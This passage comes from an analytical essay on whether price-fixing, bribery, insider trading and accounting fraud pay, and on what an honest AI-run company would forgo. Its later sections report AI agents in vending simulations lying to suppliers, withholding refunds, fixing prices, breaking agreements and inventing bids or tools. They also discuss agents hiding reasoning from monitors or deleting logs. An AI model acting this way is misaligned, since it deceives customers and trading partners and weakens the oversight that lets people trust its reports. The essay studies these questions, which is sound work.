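Boyer and Kotchoni's correction also has a weakness, because they fitted the final model only to estimates of up to 49%, which they considered the most reliable, and then applied it to the whole sample. Nearly 23% of the estimates were higher than that. If many of those cartels did raise prices by more than half, the corrected mean is too low. The median is less sensitive to extreme cases, and a range of 16% to 25% for a typical cartel covers both sides of the dispute.

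Small overcharges are also fairly common. In a cleaned version of Connor's data that Padilla and colleagues describe, 23% of cartels overcharged by less than 10%, and 7% had no measurable effect. Their explanation is that a very high price tempts each member to undercut the others, so a cartel may last longer if it raises prices less. They are consultants who appear as expert witnesses in cartel cases, but the explanation is reasonable.

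### From the length of a cartel to a yearly rate

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that the American authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in any given year. They inferred this from how long conspiracies had lasted, using data only on those the authorities had caught.

Their model assumes that cartels form at random at a steady rate, and that every cartel has the same chance of ending each year, however old it is. The yearly rate at which cartels end is then simply

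1 / average duration in years.

For example, an average duration of 5.8 years gives a rate of about 17% a year. The gaps between the cartels' starting dates show how often new ones form. If 10 form each year and last six years on average, about 60 exist at any time.

García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019) applied the same method to Spain in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, and Galano and García Oré (2026) applied it to Peru in *Probability of Cartel Detection*.

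| Place | Cartels studied | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 184 convictions, 1961–1988 | 13% to 17% |
| European Union | 86 convictions, 1969–2007 | about 13% |
| Spain | Cartels detected 2011–2018 | 10.7% |
| More than 20 developing countries | More than 200 cartels, 1995–2013 | 24% |
| Peru | Cartel decisions since 1992 | 18% to 31%, midpoint 25% |

Peru's higher rate means that the cartels on record there were shorter, lasting about four years on average if the rate is 25%. It doesn't show that Peru's authority is better at catching cartels, because the cartels may have fallen apart sooner, or the authority may have been able to prove only their last few years. An official starting date is often just the earliest date for which there is evidence, or one negotiated with the defendants. This makes cartels look shorter than they were and the estimated rate too high.

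### Ending is not the same as getting caught

A bigger problem is that cartels also end without anyone catching them, for example when a member cuts its prices or a new competitor enters the market. Harrington and Wei show in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* that the method measures the chance that a cartel ends for any reason.

Write k for the yearly chance that a cartel collapses by itself and q for the yearly chance that the authorities discover it. A cartel survives the year if neither happens, so

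chance of ending = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − q).

We can work out the left-hand side from durations, but not how it divides between k and q. The hypothetical rates below all give a 15% chance of ending. They are based on the assumption, from one of Harrington and Wei's examples, that a cartel that has just collapsed is as likely to be discovered that year as an active one.

| Discovery, per year | Collapse, per year | Average duration | Share ever discovered |
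|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 6.7 years | 100% |
| 7.5% | 8.1% | 6.7 years | 50% |
| 2% | 13.3% | 6.7 years | 13% |

The caught cartels would look the same in all three rows, so their durations can't show how many others escape. Harrington and Wei point out that many studies nevertheless treat 15% as the yearly chance of getting caught, a mistake one of them had also made. The rates in the earlier table are at best upper limits on detection.

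### Are the caught cartels typical?

Harrington and Wei show that cartels that escape detection don't necessarily last longer than those that are caught. If all cartels have the same chances of collapse and discovery, the authorities catch the same fraction of cartels at every age. The caught cartels are then a representative sample, so their average duration matches the average for all cartels.

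Differences among real cartels can bias the average duration in either direction. Unstable cartels often collapse before anyone finds them, which leaves too many long-lived cartels in the records and makes the average too long. Some cartels are easier to discover, perhaps because they sell to large companies that watch prices closely. These get caught early and appear in the records too often, which makes the average too short.

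Harrington and Wei studied 224 American cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985 to see how well the average duration of caught cartels reflects that of all cartels. They found that it could be up to 15% too low or 10% too high, which is a modest bias if their assumptions about how cartels vary are right. They also found that a cartel had about a 17% chance of ending each year. Their model gives an average discovery rate of about 9%, but this is weak evidence because they assumed from the start that discovery and collapse were equally likely, and the data couldn't separate the two.

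Nearly all of those cartels ended before 1993, when the United States strengthened its *leniency programme*, which spares a cartel member that confesses. Once a cartel has collapsed, its members lose nothing by confessing and may race to do it first. If this happened after every collapse, every cartel would eventually be discovered. Harrington and Wei tried to repeat the analysis for cartels formed from 1985 to 2004, but too many of the longer-lasting ones were missing from the data to draw any conclusions.

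Leniency can also fail to draw confessions. Peru introduced a form of it in 1996, but nobody applied while executives could still face criminal prosecution. The first application came in 2012, after a 2008 law removed the criminal penalty. Galano and García Oré caution that other factors may have played a part, but the timing suggests that harsher punishment can make detection less likely if confessing doesn't protect people from it.

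### Counting cartels like fish

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. If they mark 100 fish and later catch 50, of which 10 have marks, then about a fifth of the fish in the lake are marked, so it holds roughly 500.

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied a version of this method to companies that the European Commission had caught in cartels. If a company was caught in 1990 and again in 1998, it could presumably have been caught in the years between, so each of those years counts as one in which it escaped. His data covered 492 companies caught between 1984 and 2005, of which 94 were repeat offenders.

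He estimated that the chance of capture was under 20% in all but three years and often under 10%. The estimated chance peaked in 1993 and 1998, so a constant rate may hide large changes. The published version extends the data to 2009 and covers 588 companies. García-Verdugo and colleagues report that its estimates are mostly between 10% and 20%.

Ormosi calls this an upper limit, since companies that never get caught presumably face a lower risk than those that do. But a company may stop colluding for several years and then start again. The method would count those years as undetected collusion, making detection look less likely than it is for a company in a cartel. Park and co-authors criticise the method for ignoring such breaks. Their estimates of the yearly chance of a penalty in the United States from 1970 to 2009 range from 9% to 23%.

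Davies and Ormosi simulated the harm from both detected and undetected cartels. Under cautious assumptions, undetected cartels did at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so detected cartels accounted for at most a third of the total. This is similar to the Andersen study's estimate for misreporting, but the two estimates are unrelated.

Enforcement also stops some cartels from forming. In *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi used evidence from cartels that were legal at the time to approximate what would happen without enforcement. Their best estimate is that deterrence prevents two thirds of the potential harm. The cartels that form are presumably those that expect the largest profits or the least risk, so their gains are a poor guide to what an average company could earn by fixing prices.

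### Six years of price-fixing

Suppose a company would sell $100 million of goods a year under competition. It joins a cartel that raises prices by 16% and goes undetected for six years. If it sells the same quantity as before, it gains $16 million a year, or $96 million in total.

The American sentencing guidelines set the base fine at 20% of affected sales, which is double the presumed overcharge of 10%, to allow for other harm. The company's affected sales are $696 million (six years at $116 million), so the base fine is about $139 million. The cartel breaks even if the chance of ever getting caught is $96 million / $139 million, or 69%.

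| Overcharge | Gain over six years | Base fine | Break-even chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 million | $132 million | 45% |
| 16% | $96 million | $139 million | 69% |
| 25% | $150 million | $150 million | 100% |

At a 25% overcharge, the fine only takes back the gain, so any chance of escaping detection makes the cartel profitable. The dispute over Connor's data therefore affects whether the base fine could deter anyone, even with excellent detection. If a third of cartels are caught, the company with a 16% overcharge can expect to pay $46 million and keep $50 million.

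Outside the European Union, the length of the cartel doesn't affect these break-even rates, because the gain and the fine both grow with each year of sales. The European Union caps the fine at 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the year before the decision. If the company in the example sold nothing else, its fine would be at most about $12 million, against a gain of $96 million.

Boyer and Kotchoni report that total American fines usually fall between 15% and 80% of affected sales. Across that range, the break-even chance in the example falls from 92% to 17%. The example leaves out customer lawsuits for damages and prison terms for executives.

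Economists who have studied real cases disagree about whether cartels are profitable after penalties. Connor and Lande (2019), in *Does Crime Pay?*, conclude that the great majority of companies in cartels profit even after all penalties, including damages, and that American penalties are only 9% to 21% of the optimal level. Allain and co-authors, cited by Boyer and Kotchoni, find that most European fines from 2005 to 2012 were high enough to deter cartels.

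The disagreement comes partly from different ways of calculating a deterrent fine. Connor and Lande divide the whole gain by the chance of getting caught. With a chance of 25%, the highest that the American Antitrust Institute (2014) considers likely, the company in the example should face a fine of $384 million. Allain and co-authors divide one year's gain by the yearly chance of getting caught. With a yearly chance of 13%, the fine is $123 million. The second approach suits a cartel that reconsiders each year whether to continue, but it takes the 13% to be purely the chance of getting caught. If half of all cartels that end do so without getting caught, the fine would have to be about twice as high.

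According to Cartel Damage Claims' *Connor and Lande data*, fines recover 174% of the overcharge on average, but the median is only 19%. For fines by national authorities in the EU, two extreme cases account for much of the gap between the average and the median. The median is the better guide to a typical case, and it suggests that a typical cartel keeps most of its gain even after getting caught, unless its customers sue. Cartel Damage Claims makes its money from lawsuits against cartels, so it has an interest in showing that fines are too low, but the data are public.

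### Whether bribes pay

A bribe has a known price, and the date of the contract it buys is often known too. Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis used this to estimate the return on bribes in cases from around the world. To estimate what investors thought a contract was worth, they measured how much the company's share price rose when it won the contract, before investors knew about the bribe.

In the published version, *What Determines the Returns to Bribery?* (2021), each extra dollar of bribe is associated with an extra $6 to $9 of company value. Larger contracts attract larger bribes, so a company that doubled its bribe for the same contract might gain nothing more. Once caught, the median company had gained close to nothing from its bribe. All the cases had come to light, and bribes that stayed secret could have been worth more.

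Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied bribery cases that American regulators brought between 1978 and 2013 under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans companies from bribing foreign officials. They estimate in *Foreign Bribery* that a company that pays bribes has a 6.4% chance of facing such a case. For bribery to stop being profitable on average, that chance would have to rise to 58.5%, or penalties would have to be about nine times as large.

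The 6.4% is the least certain of these figures because it requires an estimate of how many companies pay bribes without getting caught. But even if the true chance of detection were 20%, bribery would still have been profitable on average.

Companies charged only with bribery also lost little of their reputation. The large losses came when regulators charged them with financial fraud as well. As with environmental violations, bribery usually harms people who don't do business with the company, in this case a foreign government's citizens and the company's rivals.

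American enforcement has since become less certain. On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening foreign-bribery investigations for 180 days and to review existing ones. The department issued new guidelines on 9 June. Under these, prosecutors are to prioritize bribery that involves drug cartels and other international criminal groups, harms American companies' ability to compete, or threatens national security. A senior official must approve each new investigation.

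Some enforcement continued. In November 2025 Comcel, a Guatemalan telecommunications company, agreed to pay about $118 million to resolve a bribery case. The law also remains in force, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so a later administration could pursue bribes paid during the pause.

On Karpoff, Lee and Martin's figures, weaker enforcement would change the average company's incentive to bribe only modestly, because bribery was already profitable. Halving the chance of getting caught would lower the expected penalty from about 11% of the level at which bribery breaks even to about 5%. The change could matter more to companies that were close to breaking even on bribery, or to executives who feared prison more than their company feared a fine.

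### Hidden insider trading

Insider trading usually enriches an individual rather than the company whose information they use. Researchers can count the opportunities for it more easily than for most frauds, even if they don't know who used them. Insiders profit by trading before news such as a takeover, and takeovers eventually become public.

Patel and Putniņš used American prosecutions to estimate how many insider trading cases go undetected. They jointly modelled whether someone trades illegally before an announcement and whether the authorities detect and prosecute it. For example, valuable news makes illegal trading more tempting, while heavy trading in a share makes it easier to hide. Wang's model of accounting fraud similarly separates whether a firm commits fraud from whether it is caught.

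They estimate that insider trading occurs before about one in five takeovers and one in 20 quarterly earnings announcements, and that the true amount is at least four times what the authorities prosecute. Like Wang's, this estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If regulators rarely notice certain trades, such as those that pass through several friends, the data contain little evidence of them.

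Insider trading can be very profitable. Kenneth Ahern studied illegal tips in prosecuted cases and found an average return of 35% over 21 days. Regulators may be more likely to notice very profitable trades, so the average return on undetected trades could well be lower.

American law lets the SEC recover the profit and seek a civil penalty of up to three times that amount. With the maximum penalty, a trader who makes $100,000 and gets caught ends up $300,000 behind, so insider trading breaks even if the chance of getting caught is 25%. If the penalty only equals the profit, the break-even chance is 50%. Patel and Putniņš's estimate implies that the actual chance is at most 25%. Insider trading therefore probably makes money on average, but a trader also risks prison and the end of a career.

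### The three offences side by side

The detection figures below aren't directly comparable, because the price-fixing figure is a yearly rate and the other two are the chances that an offence ever leads to a case. The price-fixing result uses the American base fine from the example.

| Offence | Gain | Chance of getting caught | Net result | Only caught cases observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing | Typical overcharge of 16% to 25% | At most about 11% to 17% a year in the US, EU and Spain | Pays unless at least 69% of cartels ever get caught, before damages and prison | Yes for detection; mostly for the overcharge |
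| Foreign bribery | $6 to $9 of company value per extra dollar of bribe | 6.4% | Pays on average unless the chance reaches 58.5% | Yes for the gain; detection comes from a model of hidden cases |
| Insider trading | 35% in 21 days | At most about 25% | Roughly breaks even or better at the maximum civil penalty, before prison | Yes for the gain; detection comes from a model of hidden cases |

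## What an honest AI-run enterprise would forgo

Suppose AI systems run two competing companies, and only one refuses to publish false accounts, fix prices or pay bribes. If those offences pay, the honest company gives up money that its rival can spend on growth. How much it gives up is a question about corporate crime that arose from a debate about who will control the long-term future once AI is very capable.

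### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which people control 99% of all resources and an AI with goals they don't share controls the other 1%. If people have AI systems that faithfully work for them, they could split into 99 groups, each as capable as the hostile AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as that AI, so people would keep about 99% of the influence.

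The argument assumes that for any strategy the hostile AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one. The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means only using one that the opponent could have used.

An honest group can't copy a strategy that depends on fraud. Christiano discusses a similar problem in the last of eleven ways he thinks the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He writes that people may care how they acquire resources, and "an agent without such scruples could potentially pull ahead." If the scruples are strong, he thinks the assumption probably fails unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expects the effect to be small, though without much confidence, and gives no estimate.

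Most of the replies to his post concern whether an AI that follows its user's short-term wishes can also plan well, and none discusses fraud. Wei Dai did raise an ethical example. He suggested that the best way to gain resources might involve running computer programs that suffer, and that a hostile AI might choose such methods because others would refuse to copy them. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure this was possible.

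In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed moral rules against certain acts as one way the assumption could fail, since a rival may be willing to "lie, cheat, steal" when good agents aren't. He distinguished such failures from arms races, in which both sides would prefer fewer weapons and so have a reason to negotiate. His usual remedy is to restrict the competition, but he worries that this could require a lot of central control.

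Courts, auditors and regulators already provide much of that control over fraud. Christiano also points out that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it. How much an honest enterprise forgoes therefore depends partly on how well everyone else enforces the law.

### Five claims the argument needs

To conclude that honesty puts an AI-run enterprise at a serious disadvantage, one has to accept five claims:

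1. Fraud has a positive private return.
2. The enterprise receives the gain, and not its managers or the shareholders who sell in time.
3. An AI-run company is about as likely to get caught as a company run by people.
4. A company can repeat the gain and scale it up.
5. Honesty brings no offsetting saving in penalties, concealment or finance.

### Does fraud pay?

Inflating a company's value stops being profitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 24.5%, based on the losses in regulators' cases. The Andersen study estimated that chance at 33%. If both figures are right, the average accounting fraud loses money, and an honest company gives up nothing by avoiding it.

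This objection is less convincing if the rival chooses its frauds carefully. An honest company gives up the option to cheat, and a rival that keeps this option can skip any fraud that would lose money. Suppose a company has ten opportunities for fraud, of which eight would lose $1 million each and two would gain $3 million each. It would lose $2 million by taking all ten but gain $6 million by taking only the two profitable ones.

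Desperate or careless managers presumably commit many frauds, so the average return could understate what a skilful cheat would earn. An AI system that estimated the odds well might be such a cheat. But nobody has shown that people or AI systems can identify profitable frauds in advance. The evidence of profit is better for foreign bribery and price-fixing, which seem to pay on average.

### Who receives the money

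Executives can profit from a fraud that costs their company far more, and shareholders who sell at an inflated price keep their gain. Neither gain makes the company a stronger competitor. If the company later has to pay a penalty, its honest rivals may benefit.

An AI manager normally has no bonus or shares. If its owners tell it to maximise the company's bank balance, it has no reason to enrich managers at the company's expense, so any frauds it commits are more likely to make money for the company. AI-run rivals might therefore cheat less often than human-run ones but more profitably.

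If owners judge an AI system on quarterly profit, it has much the same incentive to inflate that profit as an executive whose bonus depends on it. Owners who plan to sell the company may themselves want an inflated price.

### Fewer employees, fuller logs

A company with hardly any employees has fewer people who might report it. In the 2009 study of who exposes fraud, employees exposed 12% of cases and the companies themselves exposed another 30%. The table shows how the Andersen study's 33% would change if those frauds had stayed hidden.

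| Who no longer exposes fraud | Chance of getting caught | Expected result per $1 of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (as measured) | 33% | −$0.35 |
| Employees | 29% | −$0.18 |
| Employees and the company itself | 19% | +$0.21 |

On these figures, losing employees as whistleblowers would not by itself make the average fraud profitable. The calculation is rough, because somebody else would eventually have found some of the frauds that employees exposed, while some of the frauds credited to journalists probably began with an employee's tip.

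AI systems also leave records that people don't. *Safety Report August 2025* describes how Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by letting it run businesses, monitors its agents. Other AI systems read the agents' messages in overlapping sections while the agents work, and a reasoning model later searches the whole history for misconduct. The company even monitors notes it has told the agents are private. A prosecutor with such a log might find direct evidence of intent, which is very hard to get in ordinary fraud cases.

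However, the company that profits from the fraud also controls the log and might delete it. Andon Labs admits that its real-time monitors often have too little context to check whether an agent's statements are true. It also expects that more capable models could omit the real reasons for their actions from their written reasoning.

Many companies might also use the same AI model, which could cheat in the same way at all of them. Investigators who found one fraud would then know where to look for the rest, as happened with backdated options after Lie's paper. Nobody has measured how these effects balance out, so detection rates from human-run companies could be too high or too low for AI-run ones.

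### Can the gain be repeated?

Software is easy to copy, so an AI-run enterprise could try the same deception on a thousand suppliers at once. This works best for small lies that nobody bothers to check. It works less well for false accounts, because a company has to add to its overstatement each time it reports the same inflated profit.

The risk of getting caught also accumulates. Even at 2.1% a year, the lowest annual detection rate from the structural models, a company that misreports for 20 years has a 35% chance of being caught at least once. Large frauds are probably harder to hide, so the chance would be higher for a company that kept expanding its fraud. A supplier who catches a customer lying about rival quotes is also unlikely to believe the next quote that customer cites.

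### What honesty saves

An estimate of the private return to fraud should subtract both expected penalties and the cost of concealment, such as the wages of surplus workers a company hires to make its invented sales believable.

Financing could bring a bigger saving. In the model by Celentano and colleagues, investors believe every company's reported profits, so an honest company isn't rewarded for telling the truth. Overstating profit by one percentage point of assets cuts the cost of outside financing by about 1.8%. If an honest AI-run company could prove its accounts were accurate by opening its logs to lenders, it would need a discount of only about 1.8% on its financing to match a rival that had overstated by one point.

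Lenders who knew that over a third of companies misreport might well offer such a discount. They would first have to be sure the logs were complete, because a dishonest company could show them only selected logs.

### Two $100 million enterprises

Imagine two AI-run enterprises that each sell $100 million of goods a year and would each be worth $100 million if honest. One never cheats, and the table shows how much the other might gain by cheating, based on estimates from earlier sections.

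| Case | Evidence | Cheat's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The average misstatement inflates value by 2%, a third of frauds come to light, and each discovery costs as much as a regulator's case | −$0.7 million |
| Middle | Banning misreporting lowers average company value by 3.1% | +$3.2 million |
| High | A cartel raises prices by 16% for six years, and a third of cartels pay the American base fine | +$50 million |

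In the low case, the honest enterprise is better off. A rival that expected this would not commit the fraud, and the gap would be zero.

In the middle case, the gain from cheating is $3.2 million, because the honest company's value of $100 million is 3.1% less than the cheating company's $103.2 million. This figure leaves out the loss of customers who would stop dealing with the cheating company after it got caught. Subtracting the earlier rough estimate of that loss, 2.5% of the cheating company's value, reduces the gain to about $0.6 million. The gain would be larger for a new business short of cash, and much smaller for one with a rich owner.

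The high case is much larger, but an honest competitor in the same market wouldn't fall $50 million behind. If a cartel charges $116 for something that would otherwise cost $100, the honest enterprise can charge $115 without colluding. It collects almost the whole overcharge, takes some of the cartel's customers and risks no fine. The honest enterprise falls behind only if the cartel operates in a market where the enterprise doesn't sell, or if the cartel's members use their profits to drive it out.

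Bribery more clearly comes at an honest rival's expense, because only one company can win the contract. If the dishonest enterprise pays $1 million in bribes and each dollar adds $6 to $9 of company value, it gains roughly $5 million to $8 million after deducting about 11% for expected penalties. This estimate probably overstates the return, because larger contracts attract larger bribes.

The $830 billion a year that fraud is said to cost American shareholders is the wrong figure for this comparison because it measures losses. It assumes that fraud costs the average offending company 15.6% of its value. For a company worth $100 million, using that percentage as the return to fraud would count a $15.6 million loss as a $15.6 million gain.

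### Why 3.1% is not 3.1% a year

A company's value includes all the future profits its owners expect, so the 3.1% is the total value of being able to misreport for as long as the company exists. The $3.2 million is equivalent to about $260,000 a year at an 8% discount rate, or $48,000 a year at the model's own rate of 1.5%.

If both enterprises grow by 8% a year, the gap stays at 3.2%. Treating it as an extra 3.1% every year would make the gap widen over time.

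| | Today | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Honest enterprise | $100 million | $466 million |
| Cheat, with a one-time gap | $103 million | $481 million |
| Cheat, wrongly credited with 3.1% a year | $100 million | $858 million |

Whether the gain from dishonesty is one-time or annual matters for Christiano's question about who ends up with influence. Suppose honest companies hold 90% of all corporate wealth and dishonest ones hold 10%. A one-time gain of 3.2% for the dishonest companies would reduce the honest share to 89.7%, where it would stay. An extra 3.1% a year would reduce it to 83% after 20 years and about 30% after a century.

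The advantage could grow if companies kept finding new frauds and reinvested the proceeds. In the model, banning misreporting reduces yearly investment from 15.4% of the capital stock to 14.3%, which is a hint of this effect. If that gap persisted, an honest company would have about 20% less capital after 20 years. The gap would probably narrow sooner, as the dishonest company ran out of good projects. The 3.1% also already includes the lost profits. Even so, an enterprise that cares more about its size than its value might give up more than 3.1%.

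### What AI agents do in simulated businesses

These estimates come from companies run by people. The closest evidence on AI is from Vending-Bench, a test in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine. According to AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs' founders built it to see whether an AI could keep a business going through a long series of decisions. They later added Arena, in which several agents compete.

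Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current single-player version, in which the agent manages stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees for a simulated year, and the score is the average of five runs. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and averaged just over $8,000 in February 2026.

Some of that money came from dishonesty. Claude World recounts that Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier it was a loyal, exclusive customer and won a 40% price cut. It also withheld refunds, and at the end of the year it noted that this had saved "hundreds of dollars". If that means between $200 and $900, withholding refunds was worth about 2% to 11% of the final balance. This is the closest the tests come to measuring the return to dishonesty, and it relies on the agent's own account.

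Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Opus 4.8, gave up most of these practices and earned less, though it still sometimes fixed prices. Honesty may not explain the lower earnings, because Opus 4.8 also did worse on another Andon Labs test. At its highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens (units of text) as its predecessor, so it had to compress its memory of earlier events more often, which may have hurt its judgement.

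The results of competition between agents are mixed.

| Arena test in 2026 | Recorded conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April: GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 |
| June: Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices; GPT-5.5 always refused | Fable 5 came last |
| July: GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | They broke 2, 11 and 1 agreements respectively | Opus 5 reportedly had the highest average balance, $11,182 |

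The April result comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relays a post by Sam Altman. As the head of OpenAI, he had an interest in praising the company's GPT-5.5 for its clean tactics.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also describes a separate set of business simulations from June, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it, but it lied to a supplier about a rival quote and described one price-fixing plan as having "plausible deniability".

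In the July test, three agents shared a simulated San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). The agents bought drinks for $1.50. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14 itself, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

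Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to attract its rivals' customers. If three equal sellers had been sharing the market and Sol took all of it, its profit would have almost tripled until the others reacted. An honest seller could also have refused to join the agreement and charged $2.14, but it could not have talked its rivals into raising their prices first.

Opus 5 broke the most agreements. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance of the three, according to Vending Times.

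The agent with the worst recorded conduct lost in April and June but apparently won in July. Three tests are too few to show whether cheating pays, especially since the AI models differ in many other ways. Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would run the same model in the same market with and without a strict instruction to be honest, and compare the balances.

The simulations are also an unreliable guide to what these agents would do in a real business. Fable 5 justified skipping a refund partly by saying the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so it might behave better with real ones. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell simulations from reality. The balances also appear to include no fines or lawsuits, in which case they show what deception earns before any penalties.

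### Competing for customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the effects of training AI models to win over an audience. With simulated customers, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

The 6.3% increase is in sales, not profit, and it can't all be attributed to deception. Training may also have made the honest parts of the sales pitches more persuasive, in which case a truthful model could have kept some of the increase. The experiment is better evidence that competition can make an AI-run company dishonest without anyone intending it. If so, an enterprise that wants to stay honest may have to pay for extra monitoring, a cost that the five claims leave out.

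### Real businesses run by AI

AI agents have run a few real businesses, but none has been successful enough to show what cheating is worth. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in company offices, with total sales of just over $14,000. None of its agents had made a meaningful profit.

The agents more often accepted bad deals than imposed them on others. One sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Another customer got an agent to agree to sell him a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

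They did deceive people, but almost always to please a customer rather than to make money. One agent invented a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and kept insisting that the tool existed after an Andon Labs employee accused the agent of lying. Another made up a pricing team with four named members to reassure a customer that its prices were fair.

Other trials have also been small. Anthropic let Claude run a shop in its office as an early test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources. An AI-run kiosk at a newspaper went broke buying things that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. More recently, an Andon Labs shop agent called Mona made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars), according to Distill Intelligence. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what any real AI-run business gained or lost by being dishonest.
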